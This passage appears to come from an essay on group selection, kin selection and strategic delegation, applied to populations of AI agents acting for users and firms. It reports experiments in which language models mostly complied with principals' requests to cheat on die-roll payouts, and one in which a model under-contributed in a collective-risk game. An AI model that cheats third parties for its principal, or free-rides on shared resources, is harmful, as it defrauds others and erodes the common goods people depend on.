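Both kinds of model also assume that cooperation inside a group makes the group stronger. But groups sometimes face a social dilemma with one another, as when several firms' fleets of agents send requests to the same website. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) finds that selection in this case works against cooperation both within and between groups if there is no spatial structure. Some cooperation could persist in most of the versions tested with spatial structure.

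### What counts as a group of AI agents

In these models, a set of agents counts as a group only if its members affect one another's payoffs, their cooperation affects how the whole set fares, and successful sets replace or reshape the others. The last condition can be met without any bankruptcies. Cooney and colleagues note that when one group copies another's mix of strategies, the effect is the same as if the copying group had died and the other had reproduced.

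| Possible group | How one could replace another | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's fleet of agents | The firm expands its best teams, or a rival with a better fleet takes its customers | The firm may score each agent separately |
| A platform where many users' agents deal with one another | Users move to a platform with fewer problems, or other platforms copy its mix of agents | There are few platforms, and users can take their agents with them |
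| A user community, such as an open-source project | Other communities adopt its rules and agents | Members also copy agents from outside |

A firm's fleet of agents fits group selection best, because one principal controls every agent and loses when they harm each other. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies the two-level Price equation to teams, departments and firms, with better-performing groups gaining influence in an organisation. A firm could test whole teams of agents and copy the best ones intact. Cooney and Mori point to similar experiments with chickens, in which multilevel selection produced less aggressive birds. But if the firm ranks agents individually and copies the top scorers, it restores selection within groups. Even a fleet that cooperates perfectly inside the firm may treat other firms' agents badly.

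Platforms matter more for agents with rival principals, but they fit the models less well. Suppose users on a platform copy one another's agents about once a week, while one platform replaces another about once every five years (260 weeks). A platform's success would then have to be 130 times as sensitive to payoffs as an individual agent's to reach the earlier model's threshold of 0.5. In the contest model, a unit of payoff would have to raise the rate at which users copy an agent by no more than about 0.4%, even if cooperative platforms won every contest. These rates are invented, but prompts will probably spread much faster than platforms replace one another.

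Platforms are also few and large, which is the worst arrangement under Traulsen and Nowak's rule. When a platform fails, its users may carry their aggressive agents to other platforms. This would make the remaining platforms more alike and reduce the variance that between-group selection depends on.

User communities come closer to the favourable case of many small groups. A project with twenty contributors can notice when somebody's agent floods its reviewers, and other projects can copy its rules within days. It is less clear whether they copy enough. A project that adopts a successful neighbour's written policy does not inherit the neighbour's behaviour if its members keep their old agents. Members who belong to several projects also bring agents from one to another, and in the two groups of ten, exchanging a single pair turned a rise in cooperation into a fall.

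Good data on how often groups of AI agents replace one another, in any of these senses, would do more to settle the question than another model. De Vargas Roditi and colleagues needed to know how the cooperators' share changes inside a group of bacteria, how a group's growth depends on that share, and how cooperators are distributed across groups. Platforms already have many of the records needed to estimate the same quantities for agents. If a platform's growth did not depend on how its agents treat one another, the between-group covariance would be zero, and faster turnover among platforms would not help cooperators.

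## The dispute over kin selection and group selection

When a platform full of cooperating agents outgrows its rivals, a biologist could describe the growth as either group selection or kin selection. In the kin selection description, cooperators on the platform deal mostly with other cooperators, so the benefits of cooperating go mainly to agents with the same trait. Biologists have argued for decades about whether kin selection and group selection are different processes or the same one. For AI agents, the answer matters only if the two descriptions lead to different predictions or interventions.

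### Hamilton's rule as a general claim

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton proposed that selection favors helping when rb > c, where r is the relatedness of helper and recipient, b is the recipient's gain in fitness and c is the helper's loss. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) recount in *The evolution of eusociality* that r originally meant the fraction of genes two individuals share through common descent. This fraction is 1/2 for siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, so a helper that loses 1 unit of fitness must give a sibling more than 2 units or a cousin more than 8.

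Hamilton later moved to a statistical definition. Let p be 1 if an individual has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be the same for its partner. Relatedness is then a regression coefficient, the slope of the line that best predicts q from p:

r = Cov(p, q) / Var(p)

For a trait that is either present or absent, this equals the difference in probabilities that defined assortment earlier.

Van Veelen (2025) shows in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* how the rule follows from the Price equation. Suppose that an individual's fitness is a constant, minus c if it cooperates, plus b if its partner does, plus random noise. If copies behave like their originals, mean fitness times the change in the frequency of cooperators equals the covariance of fitness and p:

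−c Var(p) + b Cov(p, q) = (rb − c) Var(p)

A variance can't be negative, so cooperation spreads exactly when rb > c.

The claim that Hamilton's rule is fully general relies on fitting a straight line to the fitnesses in a population and calling the coefficients b and −c, which anyone can do for any population. In *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017), the philosopher Jonathan Birch notes that the rule then covers all natural selection, including cases where r is zero or is high for reasons other than family ties. He adds that what such an abstract rule explains is open to debate.

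On the statistical definition, relatedness depends on how similarly two agents behave compared with the rest of the population, not on whether they share a model. This weakens Hendrycks's suggestion that kin selection would make AI systems favour one another over humans. If all AI systems share a feature that humans lack, that feature doesn't vary among them, and helping AI systems in general gives no variant an advantage over any other. Kin selection would favour helping only systems that resemble the helper more than its average competitor does.

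### One change, several ways to split it

In 1975 Hamilton used the Price equation to divide the same evolutionary change among levels of selection. The two groups of ten from the previous section show how the accounts compare. One group started with eight cooperators and the other with two, and mean fitness times the change in cooperation was 0.02.

Splitting by relatedness gives the same total. Relatedness to the group as a whole is 0.36 and the variance of the trait is 0.25. With b = 3 and c = 1 as before, the total is (3 × 0.36 − 1) × 0.25 = 0.02.

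But an agent also gets back 0.3 of its own contribution. If only the other nine members count as recipients, the cost is 0.7, the benefit is 2.7 and relatedness is about 0.29.

| How the change is split | Part against cooperation | Part for cooperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within groups and between groups | −0.16 | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Cost and benefit, with the whole group as recipient | −0.25 | +0.27 | 0.02 |
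| Cost and benefit, with the other nine as recipients | −0.175 | +0.195 | 0.02 |

The agents behave identically in every row. Even relatedness changes from 0.36 to 0.29 only because an agent no longer counts as its own partner. De Vargas Roditi and colleagues applied both kin selection and group selection accounts to their bacteria, and calculated relatedness from how much the mix of bacteria varied between colonies.

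However the effects are split, each benefit should count only once. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend Hamilton's approach against a proposal to credit individuals with both the help they give and the help they receive. Suppose two identical agents each give up 1 unit so that the other gains 3. Each ends up 2 better off, so the pair gains 4. Counting both help given and help received would credit each agent with 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, or 10 for the pair. A firm that scored its agents this way would overestimate the value of cooperation.

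### The attack of 2010 and the reply by 137 biologists

Hamilton's theory dominated the study of social behaviour when Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson attacked it in *Nature* in August 2010. They objected to *inclusive fitness*, which adds up an action's effects on the fitness of the actor and everyone else, weighting each effect by the actor's relatedness to the individual affected. The entomologist Edward O. Wilson had once been one of the theory's main proponents, according to Woodford (2019) in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*.

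Nowak and colleagues' test case was eusociality, in which some members of a colony give up reproduction to raise others' young. In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, which makes sisters more closely related (3/4) than mothers and daughters (1/2). Hamilton had suggested that this explained why eusociality was so common in those insects. But biologists then found eusocial beetles, shrimps and mole rats that lack this system, while tens of thousands of wasp species that have it are not eusocial. Nowak and colleagues argued that having a nest worth defending mattered more, and that close relatedness was a consequence of eusociality rather than its cause.

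Their broader mathematical objection was that calculations of inclusive fitness need weak selection, effects that add up, interactions between pairs, and special kinds of population structure. In many models, they wrote, cooperation wins if "something" exceeds c/b, but that something usually isn't relatedness.

They also pointed out that two populations can have the same relatedness even though selection favours cooperation in only one. For example, Ohtsuki and colleagues compared several ways that strategies can spread on a network. In one, neighbours compete to fill a dead individual's place. In another, each new copy replaces one of its parent's neighbours. If everyone has the same number of neighbours and payoffs don't affect reproduction, neighbours end up equally similar in both cases. Yet selection can favour cooperation only in the first, because in the second an individual competes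 with the neighbours it helps.

A defender of inclusive fitness can answer that a proper calculation includes the harm from this extra competition. Nowak and colleagues agree that the calculation must include it, which is one reason they don't consider the method simpler than ordinary models.

Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011) replied in *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, signed by 137 biologists, that Nowak and colleagues had confused a general theory with particular models. Researchers often assume weak selection or additive effects to make a model solvable, but the theory requires neither. They also said biologists already knew that the unusual sex determination of ants and bees played only a minor part in the evolution of eusociality. Inclusive fitness, they said, explained why eusociality had evolved only in monogamous lineages.

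Defenders of inclusive fitness theory drew their main evidence from sex allocation, the way parents divide their investment between sons and daughters. The theory had explained up to 96% of the variance in sex ratios across species and 66% within species, compared with an average of 5.4% for studies in ecology and evolution. This comparison favors the theory because it sets the theory's best results against an average for the whole field, but a theory that predicts sex ratios this well is plainly useful.

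Both sides accepted that inclusive fitness and standard population genetics give the same results wherever the inclusive fitness calculation is valid. Nowak and colleagues concluded that inclusive fitness was an unnecessary step, while Abbot and colleagues considered it sound but conceded that it was not the only way to model evolution.

The disagreement about biology later narrowed. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, still accused critics of "dubious mathematics". But Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, took Nowak and Allen to mean only that when relatedness (r) is high and constant, other factors decide which species become eusocial. Queller and his co-authors replied that this was obvious from Hamilton's rule, because if r is fixed, only b and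 c can make a difference.

### Where one formula is not enough

Traulsen and Nowak had presented group selection as a distinct process, at work in everything from the first cells to national economies. Lehmann and colleagues showed that kin selection theory could produce all the results of their model. The rule for m groups of n members, b/c > 1 + n/m, can also be rearranged as

m/(m + n) > c/b

This has the form of Hamilton's rule, with m/(m + n) in place of r. Calling the process kin selection doesn't change how many agents a platform can hold before selection favours defectors.

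Van Veelen has long argued that such translations don't always work. In 2014 he, Shishi Luo and Burton Simon published a group selection model in which relatedness would need a different definition for every setting of the model's parameters. They could follow the population over time using an equation for the whole distribution of groups, similar to the one Cooney and colleagues use, but they could not do this using inclusive fitness.

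His 2025 work offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Instead of one Hamilton's rule, there is a family of rules, one for each way that fitness can depend on an individual's behaviour and its partner's. The familiar rule fits cases where costs and benefits simply add up. If cooperators gain or lose an extra amount d when they meet, the appropriate rule has another term:

rb + [r + (1 − r)x]d > c

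Here x is the fraction of cooperators in the population, and the expression in square brackets is the probability that a cooperator's partner also cooperates.

Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.2. Then rb is 0.6, which is less than c, so cooperation declines. But if two cooperating assistants each gain another 1 when they meet, perhaps because their reports on a service's load are more useful together, the condition becomes 0.8 + 0.8x > 1. Cooperation then spreads if more than a quarter of the assistants already cooperate.

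The classical rule can still describe this population if b and c come from a regression, but both values change with the share of cooperators. At 10% cooperators, the regression gives b = 3.23 and c = 0.77, so rb (0.65) is less than c and cooperation declines. At 50%, it gives b = 3.5 and c = 0.5, so rb (0.7) is greater than c and cooperation spreads. The rule gives the correct direction of change in both cases. But a platform that estimated b and c while cooperators were rare, and treated them as fixed, would wrongly conclude that cooperation could never spread.

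Van Veelen concedes that the classical rule, with the benefit b and cost c estimated by regression, always gets the direction of selection right. But he objects that simpler and more complicated rules do too, so correctness is not a reason to prefer it. He argues that the better rule is the one whose costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes.

Levin and Grafen, who defend inclusive fitness, also concede in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019) that it is undefined to the extent that effects aren't additive, although the regression version of Hamilton's rule still works. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a 2025 commentary on van Veelen's work, points out that his method describes selection in more meaningful terms but doesn't predict its outcome, which has to be specified in advance.

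### Equal formulas and equal causes

A regression coefficient can differ from the effect of changing an individual's behaviour. In *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* (2016), the philosophers Samir Okasha and Johannes Martens compared the cost of cooperating given by a regression with the cost that a hypothetical experiment would find, and found that the two differed.

When 10% of the assistants that share load reports cooperate, for example, the regression gives a cost of 0.77. But if a developer makes a defecting assistant cooperate, the assistant loses 1 and gets the extra benefit only when its partner cooperates, which happens 8% of the time, so its user loses 0.92 on average. Anyone deciding whether to change assistants' instructions needs the 0.92 figure. Wild and West state explicitly that they assume a causal relationship between social behaviour and reproductive success, and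 that they use regression to model this relationship rather than discover it.

Splitting selection into between-group and within-group parts raises a similar problem. Suppose some assistants translate more accurately than others, without affecting other assistants. Each accurate translator leaves two copies, and each of the rest leaves one. If one group of ten has eight accurate translators and another group of ten has two, the between-group part of the change is 0.09 and the within-group part is 0.16. More than a third of the change then counts as between-group selection, although the groups differ only in which assistants they contain.

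A method called contextual analysis avoids this mistake by estimating the effect of an individual's own trait separately from the effect of its group's composition. For the translators, the group effect is zero. In the public goods game, the group effect is +3 and the effect of an agent's own cooperation is −1. Hamilton's rule has the same numbers when the whole group is the recipient, which is one reason it is hard to tell which side researchers are on from the method they use.

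Contextual analysis can mislead too. If a firm keeps the three best agents from every team, an agent's chances of being kept depend on its teammates, so the analysis shows a group effect even though no team outcompetes another.

Rearranging the groups would change the outcome for the cooperators but not for the translators. If each group of translators had five accurate members, accurate translation would still rise from 50% to 67% of the population, as it does when the groups have eight and two. If each group in the public goods game had five cooperators, cooperation would fall from 50% to 37.5% instead of rising slightly.

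Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies on models of group or multilevel selection. Of the 68 that discussed whether kin selection and group selection are equivalent, 12 accepted equivalence without reservation, 39 treated it as dependent on the case, 14 accepted that the formulas match but argued that the explanations differ, and 3 rejected it. The exact proportions aren't very reliable, because one person classified all the studies and the search left out much work on kin selection that doesn't mention groups. Still, rejection seems to be rare even among researchers who study group selection.

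Martins and Nomura also distinguish two outcomes that people call multilevel selection. One is a change in how common an individual trait is in a population divided into groups, and the other is a change in how common different kinds of group are. Among agents, one can happen without the other. If a cooperative platform doubled its number of agents and no other platform copied it or closed down, cooperative agents would become more common while the share of platforms that are cooperative stayed the same.

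### Hens selected by the cage

Poultry breeders tested these ideas on animals that harmed one another. Breeding from the hens that individually laid the most eggs had produced aggressive birds. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed the daughters of each rooster together in a cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on the cage's results.

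Annual mortality in these cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. Yearly egg production per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mostly because hens lived longer. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, while the rate of laying rose from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hen-days.

Supporters of group selection cite the experiment because Muir selected whole cages, while supporters of kin selection cite it because the hens in each cage were relatives, so a hen that spared her cagemates helped birds likely to carry the same genes. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper on the hens' behaviour, describe selection based on "kin's group performance information", a phrase consistent with both interpretations.

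In 2007 Piter Bijma, Muir and Johan van Arendonk published a formula that includes both explanations. It predicts how much a population's average performance changes in one generation:

response = (i/σ) × {[g + r + (n − 2)gr]V + (1 − g)(1 − r)C}

The symbols mean:

- n is the number of individuals in a group.
- r is the relatedness between different members of the group.
- g is the weight that a breeder gives to each groupmate's performance, compared with 1 for the candidate's own. It is 0 for individual selection and 1 for selection of whole groups.
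- V is the variance of the total heritable effect that individuals have on their group, including themselves.
- C is the covariance between an individual's heritable effect on its own performance and that total effect.
- i is the intensity of selection, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores that the breeder uses.

Swapping g and r leaves everything in the curly brackets unchanged. If both are 0, only C remains. C is negative when hens do well mainly by harming their cagemates, and choosing the best individual layers then reduces average egg production. If either g or r is 1, the term with C disappears, and average performance rises as long as there is heritable variation in total effects.

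In the public goods game with groups of ten, defecting gains an agent 0.7 and reduces the group's total by 2. For a trait with a variance of 1, V = 4 and C = −1.4. If agents in a group are unrelated (r = 0), selection raises the average payoff only when the weight on group scoring, g, exceeds about 0.26. If the selector ignores groupmates (g = 0), r must exceed about 0.26. Users would also have to give other people's losses a weight of about 0.26 before they preferred a cooperating assistant. When r and g are both positive, slightly more than 0.1 of each is enough, because relatedness and group scoring reinforce each other.

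Muir selected whole cages, so g was 1 and the formula predicts improvement even among unrelated hens. Relatives should improve faster, with cages of nine half-sisters improving between 1.7 and 3 times as fast as cages of unrelated birds, depending on how much of the variation between cages is heritable. The experiment couldn't test this because it had no cages of unrelated birds.

In 2013, Muir and colleagues compared Japanese quail living with relatives to quail living in random groups, selecting on both individual and group performance. Body weight responded about ten times as strongly when the birds lived with relatives. These results fitted the theory's predictions, so supporters of kin selection and of group selection could both reasonably cite the hen results as evidence for their view.

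### What the dispute changes for agents

Once it is clear how a population of agents behaves and reproduces, analyzing selection by group or by relatedness gives the same predictions. Calling copies of one model "kin" does not change those predictions either.

Predictions change when costs and benefits depend on how many others cooperate, as with the assistants that share load reports. They also change when agents compete mainly with those they help, as when a firm ranks each assistant only against its teammates.

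Causes matter most when someone wants to change the result. Suppose the most cooperative platform is growing fastest. Cooperation could be causing the growth, or the platform might have faster servers and happen to attract considerate users. Either explanation fits a positive covariance between cooperation and growth. Researchers could test them by assigning cooperating agents to platforms at random. Platforms that receive more cooperators should grow faster if cooperation is responsible, but the assignment should make little difference if the servers are.

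A developer who tests different variants together and scores each one separately has g and r near 0 in the hen formula, which favours defectors in the public goods game. The developer can raise g by scoring whole teams, or raise r by testing each variant in a team of its own copies. In a team of copies, ten cooperators earn 2 each and ten defectors earn nothing, so even individual scores favour the cooperating variant.

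Both remedies work only while the developer does the selecting. Once users choose agents by their own results and the variant meets other companies' agents at random, g and r return to near 0.

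## Whether principals gain from agents that harm others

Users who choose agents by their own results will spread a harmful agent only if it leaves them, or seems to leave them, better off than a considerate one would. In the public goods game it always does, because defecting gains an agent's principal 0.7 whatever the others do. In other settings, the gain can depend on how the other side reacts. Economists have studied such reactions since the 1980s in work on *strategic delegation*, the choice of an agent whose aims differ from one's own to change what rivals do.

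### An aggressive agent as a commitment

The economist John Vickers showed in 1985 that a firm's owners (the principals) can make more profit by hiring a manager (the agent) who doesn't try to maximise profit. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) examined which incentives competing owners would give their managers.

Suppose firms A and B sell the same product. Each decides how much to make, and every extra unit lowers the price by 1. Demand is such that the price would exceed the unit cost by 30 if almost nothing were on sale. If A makes a units and B makes b, then

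A's profit = a(30 − a − b)

A's best output is (30 − b)/2, and B's is (30 − a)/2. If both owners run their own firms, each makes 10 units and earns 100.

Now A's owner hires a manager and tells them to maximise profit plus a bonus of s for each unit sold. The manager makes (30 + s − b)/2 units. B's owner sees this and cuts back, which gives

- A's output: 10 + 2s/3
- B's output: 10 − s/3

Not counting the manager's pay, A's profit is highest when s is 7.5. A then makes 15 units and earns 112.5, while B makes 7.5 and earns 56.25.

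A's owner gains because B does best to produce less when its rival is bound to produce a lot, not because the manager is better than the owner at running the firm. The owner could not get the same result by announcing an output of 15, because once B had cut its output to 7.5, the owner would want to make only 11.25 units, and B would know that.

B's owner can also hire an aggressive manager. If each owner picks the best bonus given the other's, both settle on 6. Each firm then makes 12 units and earns 72. With 6 as the only bonus available, the profits are:

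| | B's owner runs B | B hires an aggressive manager |
|---|---|---|
| A's owner runs A | A 100, B 100 | A 64, B 112 |
| A hires an aggressive manager | A 112, B 64 | A 72, B 72 |

Each owner does better with an aggressive manager whatever the other does, but if both hire one, both do worse than if neither had. This is a social dilemma between the owners, though their customers gain from the lower price.

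The result reverses when firms compete on price. Suppose two firms make somewhat different products at no cost, and each firm's unit sales equal 12 minus its own price plus 0.8 times its rival's price. If the owners set the prices, both charge 10 and earn 100. If they appoint managers, they do best to choose ones who like high prices, because a rival responds to a high price by raising its own. Both firms then charge about 13.6 and earn about 126, at their customers' expense. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) found the same contrast. Delegation makes firms more competitive when they choose quantities and more collusive when they choose prices.

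Whether an aggressive agent benefits its principal depends on whether others give way. Other programs often do on a shared online service, because much networking software waits longer after each failed request. An assistant that keeps retrying gets the capacity that the waiting programs leave unused. But a purchasing agent that always demands a steep discount gains nothing if sellers respond by raising their opening prices.

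### When rivals cannot see the agent

B can react to A's aggressive manager only if it knows about the manager. Suppose it doesn't know and goes on making 10 units. If the manager makes 15, the price is only 5 above cost, so A earns 75 and B earns 50. A's 75 is 37.5 less than it earned when B knew about the manager, and 25 less than it earned with no aggressive manager.

If B cut its output to 7.5 anyway, guessing that A has an aggressive manager, A's owner could secretly tell the manager to make 11.25 units and earn about 127. So B has no reason to cut its output in response to a threat that A's owner would rather not carry out. The only outputs that neither side wants to change are 10 each, the same as without delegation.

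Katz (1991) concluded in *Game-Playing Agents* that hidden contracts make no difference when everyone knows that a suitable contract would solve the usual problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Hidden contracts can make a difference when those conditions don't hold, which could easily happen with AI agents because users have to choose among the agents that exist. If every assistant on the market is known to be pushy, rivals can expect a pushy one without seeing anyone's instructions.

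*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that when neither side randomises, even a little noise in what the second mover sees removes the advantage of moving first, just as if the second mover saw nothing. If B is certain that A's owner has chosen an aggressive manager, B will dismiss any sign to the contrary as an error. A's owner can then switch to a milder manager without B reacting, so B should not have been certain. Real rivals are rarely so sure of each other's plans, and may well respond to noisy evidence.

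It is unclear how easily others can tell what an AI agent will do. Willis and colleagues expect an assistant's exact strategy to be opaque even to its user, which makes it difficult to prove to anyone else. But thousands of people may deal with copies of the same product and learn how it behaves. Most users can't retrain it, so its reputation for refusing to back down could be more credible than anything they said themselves.

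### When selection rewards spite

With a hidden aggressive manager, A earned 75 and B earned 50. A's owner lost money, but if investors kept the more profitable firm, they would keep A.

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, argued against the economist Milton Friedman's suggestion that firms survive by behaving as if they maximised profit. A firm with market power may do something that lowers its own profit but lowers its competitors' profits more, which Schaffer calls spiteful behaviour. This makes the firm less likely to survive than if it had maximised its profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

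In the example, both firms sell at the same price, so whichever produces more earns more profit as long as the price exceeds the cost per unit. If the less profitable firm always copies its rival's output and then tries producing slightly more, output keeps rising until each firm produces 15 units and neither makes a profit.

Comparing each agent with a wider population removes the advantage of spite, as with pairs in the public goods game. Suppose four firms operate in two separate markets, two in each. One becomes aggressive and earns 75, while its rival earns 50. The two firms in the other market still earn 100 each, so the other three firms average about 83. An investor comparing all four would now drop the aggressive firm's methods.

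Spite can evolve even in a large population if people compare only nearby results. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, changed the standard replicator equation so that selection depended on local outcomes instead of the state of the whole population, and found that spite could evolve readily. A user who switches assistants because a colleague got the last appointment is making this kind of local comparison.

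*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among language models. In its collective-risk game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total reaches 120, players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose it with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units.

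A player who contributes less than another in the same group keeps more, whether or not the group succeeds. The model Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds and then nothing. Suppose it does this in a group with five players who each contribute 20 in total, with p = 0.9. The total is 118, so the group misses its target by 2. Qwen's principal can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2 each. If Qwen had contributed 2 more units, everyone would have kept 20. Its principal therefore finishes 0.2 units ahead of the others, but 17.8 units worse off than if the group had met its target.

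Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from games between pairs of models to calculate which models would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six agents, all in one group, selection favoured Qwen. At p = 0.9, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% if somebody picked a model at random. In populations of seven or eight, selection at moderate and high risk instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed an equal share. At low risk, Qwen did best in both small and large populations.

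These results come from five models in one game, and the winners changed when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the models. But the results fit Schaffer's argument well.

### Which preferences survive

Strategic delegation assumes that principals understand the game and choose their agents' aims deliberately. Selection could produce the same aims without planning if people copy the agents that earn more. Economists study this by giving each player preferences that guide its behaviour but may differ from the payoffs that determine its success. For example, an assistant might act as if it cared about other users, while people decided whether to copy it based only on its own user's results.

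Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, challenged the idea that evolution must favour players who pursue their actual payoffs. They found that in almost every game, some distortion of a player's aims benefits that player because of how opponents respond to it. The sales bonus in the two-firm example is one such distortion.

Those responses again depend on what opponents can see. In 2007 the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya compared populations in which players could see each other's preferences with populations in which they could not. With hidden preferences, a stable outcome had to be a Nash equilibrium, where no player could get a higher payoff by changing its action alone, so everyone defects in a one-off social dilemma. With visible preferences, a stable outcome had to be efficient, which in a typical social dilemma means that everyone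 cooperates.

This is compatible with the two-firm example, where visible managers reduced both firms' profits, because the two models allow different kinds of newcomers. Dekel and his co-authors allowed any preferences, including those of newcomers that behave like everyone else towards existing players but coordinate on something better with one another. An inefficient population can't keep such newcomers out. In the two-firm example, a manager with a simple sales bonus can't treat its own kind differently.

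Concern for others can also survive when preferences are hidden, if similar agents tend to meet. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, considered pairs of players who get payoff π(x, y) when they do x and their partner does y. They define a type of player, *homo moralis*, that acts to maximise

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the player's own payoff, and π(x, x) is the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way. The weight κ, which runs from 0 to 1, is the player's degree of morality. A player with κ = 0 is purely self-interested, and one with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if everybody did it.

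Alger and Weibull's main result is that, when rare newcomers appear, selection favours players whose κ equals r, the assortment in the population. A newcomer with different preferences meets its own type with probability r, so to that extent it faces the consequences of its own behaviour being common. Players with κ = r already take those consequences into account, so the newcomer has no strategy that does better. Self-interested players lose out whenever r is positive and payoffs depend on what the partner does.

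In a pair where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, such a player cooperates if 3κ > 1, which is Hamilton's rule with κ in place of r. In the two-firm example, each firm would make 30/(3 + κ) units. At κ = 1/3, each would make 9 units and earn a profit of 108, compared with 10 units and 100 under pure self-interest.

Among anonymous agents that meet at random, r is zero, and so is the degree of morality that selection favours.

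### What people ask their agents to do

Users don't choose only by results, so experiments on their choices are important evidence. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed Americans about self-driving cars for a 2016 article in *Science*. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy different cars. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers, but 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a relative to save more people.

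People may therefore approve of considerate agents and still want a different kind for themselves. The conflict was unusually stark, though, because very few decisions by AI agents involve the user's life. The question was also hypothetical, since participants couldn't buy the product.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested what people do with small amounts of real money. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others left the reporting to a machine and instructed it in one of three ways. The results were very similar in two experiments with 597 and 801 people:

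| How participants reported | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the decline to cheating feeling less wrong when people don't have to ask for it explicitly. Someone who writes "report a six whenever I roll a one" is plainly asking the machine to cheat, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine. The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest and a person choosing at random would have picked it 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

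In another experiment, 390 people wrote ordinary instructions for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than humans. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, even though they were paid to follow instructions, while the language models overwhelmingly complied. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and current models may refuse more often. Specific prohibitions reduced cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

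In these experiments, cheating reliably earned the principal money at the researchers' expense. Delegation has had different effects in games where harming the group also harms the principal.

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) had people play the same game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models, with a 90% risk of losing everything. Some participants played for themselves. Others chose one of five simple programs to play for them, or set the rules for their own. The programs had letters instead of names, so participants couldn't pick one because its name sounded fair.

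Groups reached the target in 8 of 12 games when people played for themselves, 13 of 15 when they chose a program, and 7 of 8 when they customised one. Participants who chose a program picked ones that never contributed less often than the researchers' model of human play had predicted. With so few groups, chance could explain the difference in success rates, since two more successes among the groups who played for themselves would have nearly closed the gap.

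Delegation might help because people have to commit to a policy before anyone has provoked them. Fernández Domingos and colleagues review earlier work by Celso de Melo and colleagues in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them. People were just as fair without a machine when they had to write down in advance what they would do in every situation. If that is the reason, users who set a general policy for their assistants might be more considerate than users who approve each request as it arrives.

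But contributing was also in each player's own interest. If the other five contribute 100 units in total, a player who contributes 20 keeps 20, while one who contributes nothing keeps 4 on average. An assistant on a busy service is rarely so decisive. The review also cites negotiation studies in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are when negotiating directly.

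Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 460 people in 115 groups of four, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*. They lowered the risk to 50%, so a group's expected payoff was the same whether its members split the contribution equally or contributed nothing. Each group played twice, and participants who delegated could reprogram their agents between games.

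When players could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round, delegating groups contributed more than groups that played for themselves, but were not clearly more successful. Delegating groups averaged 92 units in the first game, against a target of 80, and almost exactly 80 after reprogramming. When players could also contribute 1 or 3 units, delegating groups contributed no more than the others and reached the target less often, while 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached it. People used the extra choices to adjust during the game, and programs fixed in advance did this less well.

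In both experiments, inequality was also higher when people delegated. Most participants in the 2022 experiment said they would rather play for themselves next time. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, suggests that inequality may explain this reluctance and could slow the adoption of agents even where they help the group.

Models may not act selfishly even when users ask them to. Huynh and colleagues told models that only their own final payoff mattered. At 90% risk, three of the five still contributed about 20 units each, while Qwen's contribution fell to about 10. When there was no risk, and contributing was therefore a waste, the same instruction cut Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution from 20.9 to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4. The instruction had the most effect where contributing did not benefit the principal.

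Selection can nevertheless act on differences between principals' instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment by Alex Imas and colleagues in which the results of delegated negotiations still varied substantially between principals. If some users' instructions consistently get better deals, other users have a reason to copy those instructions.

### Costs that fall on shared websites

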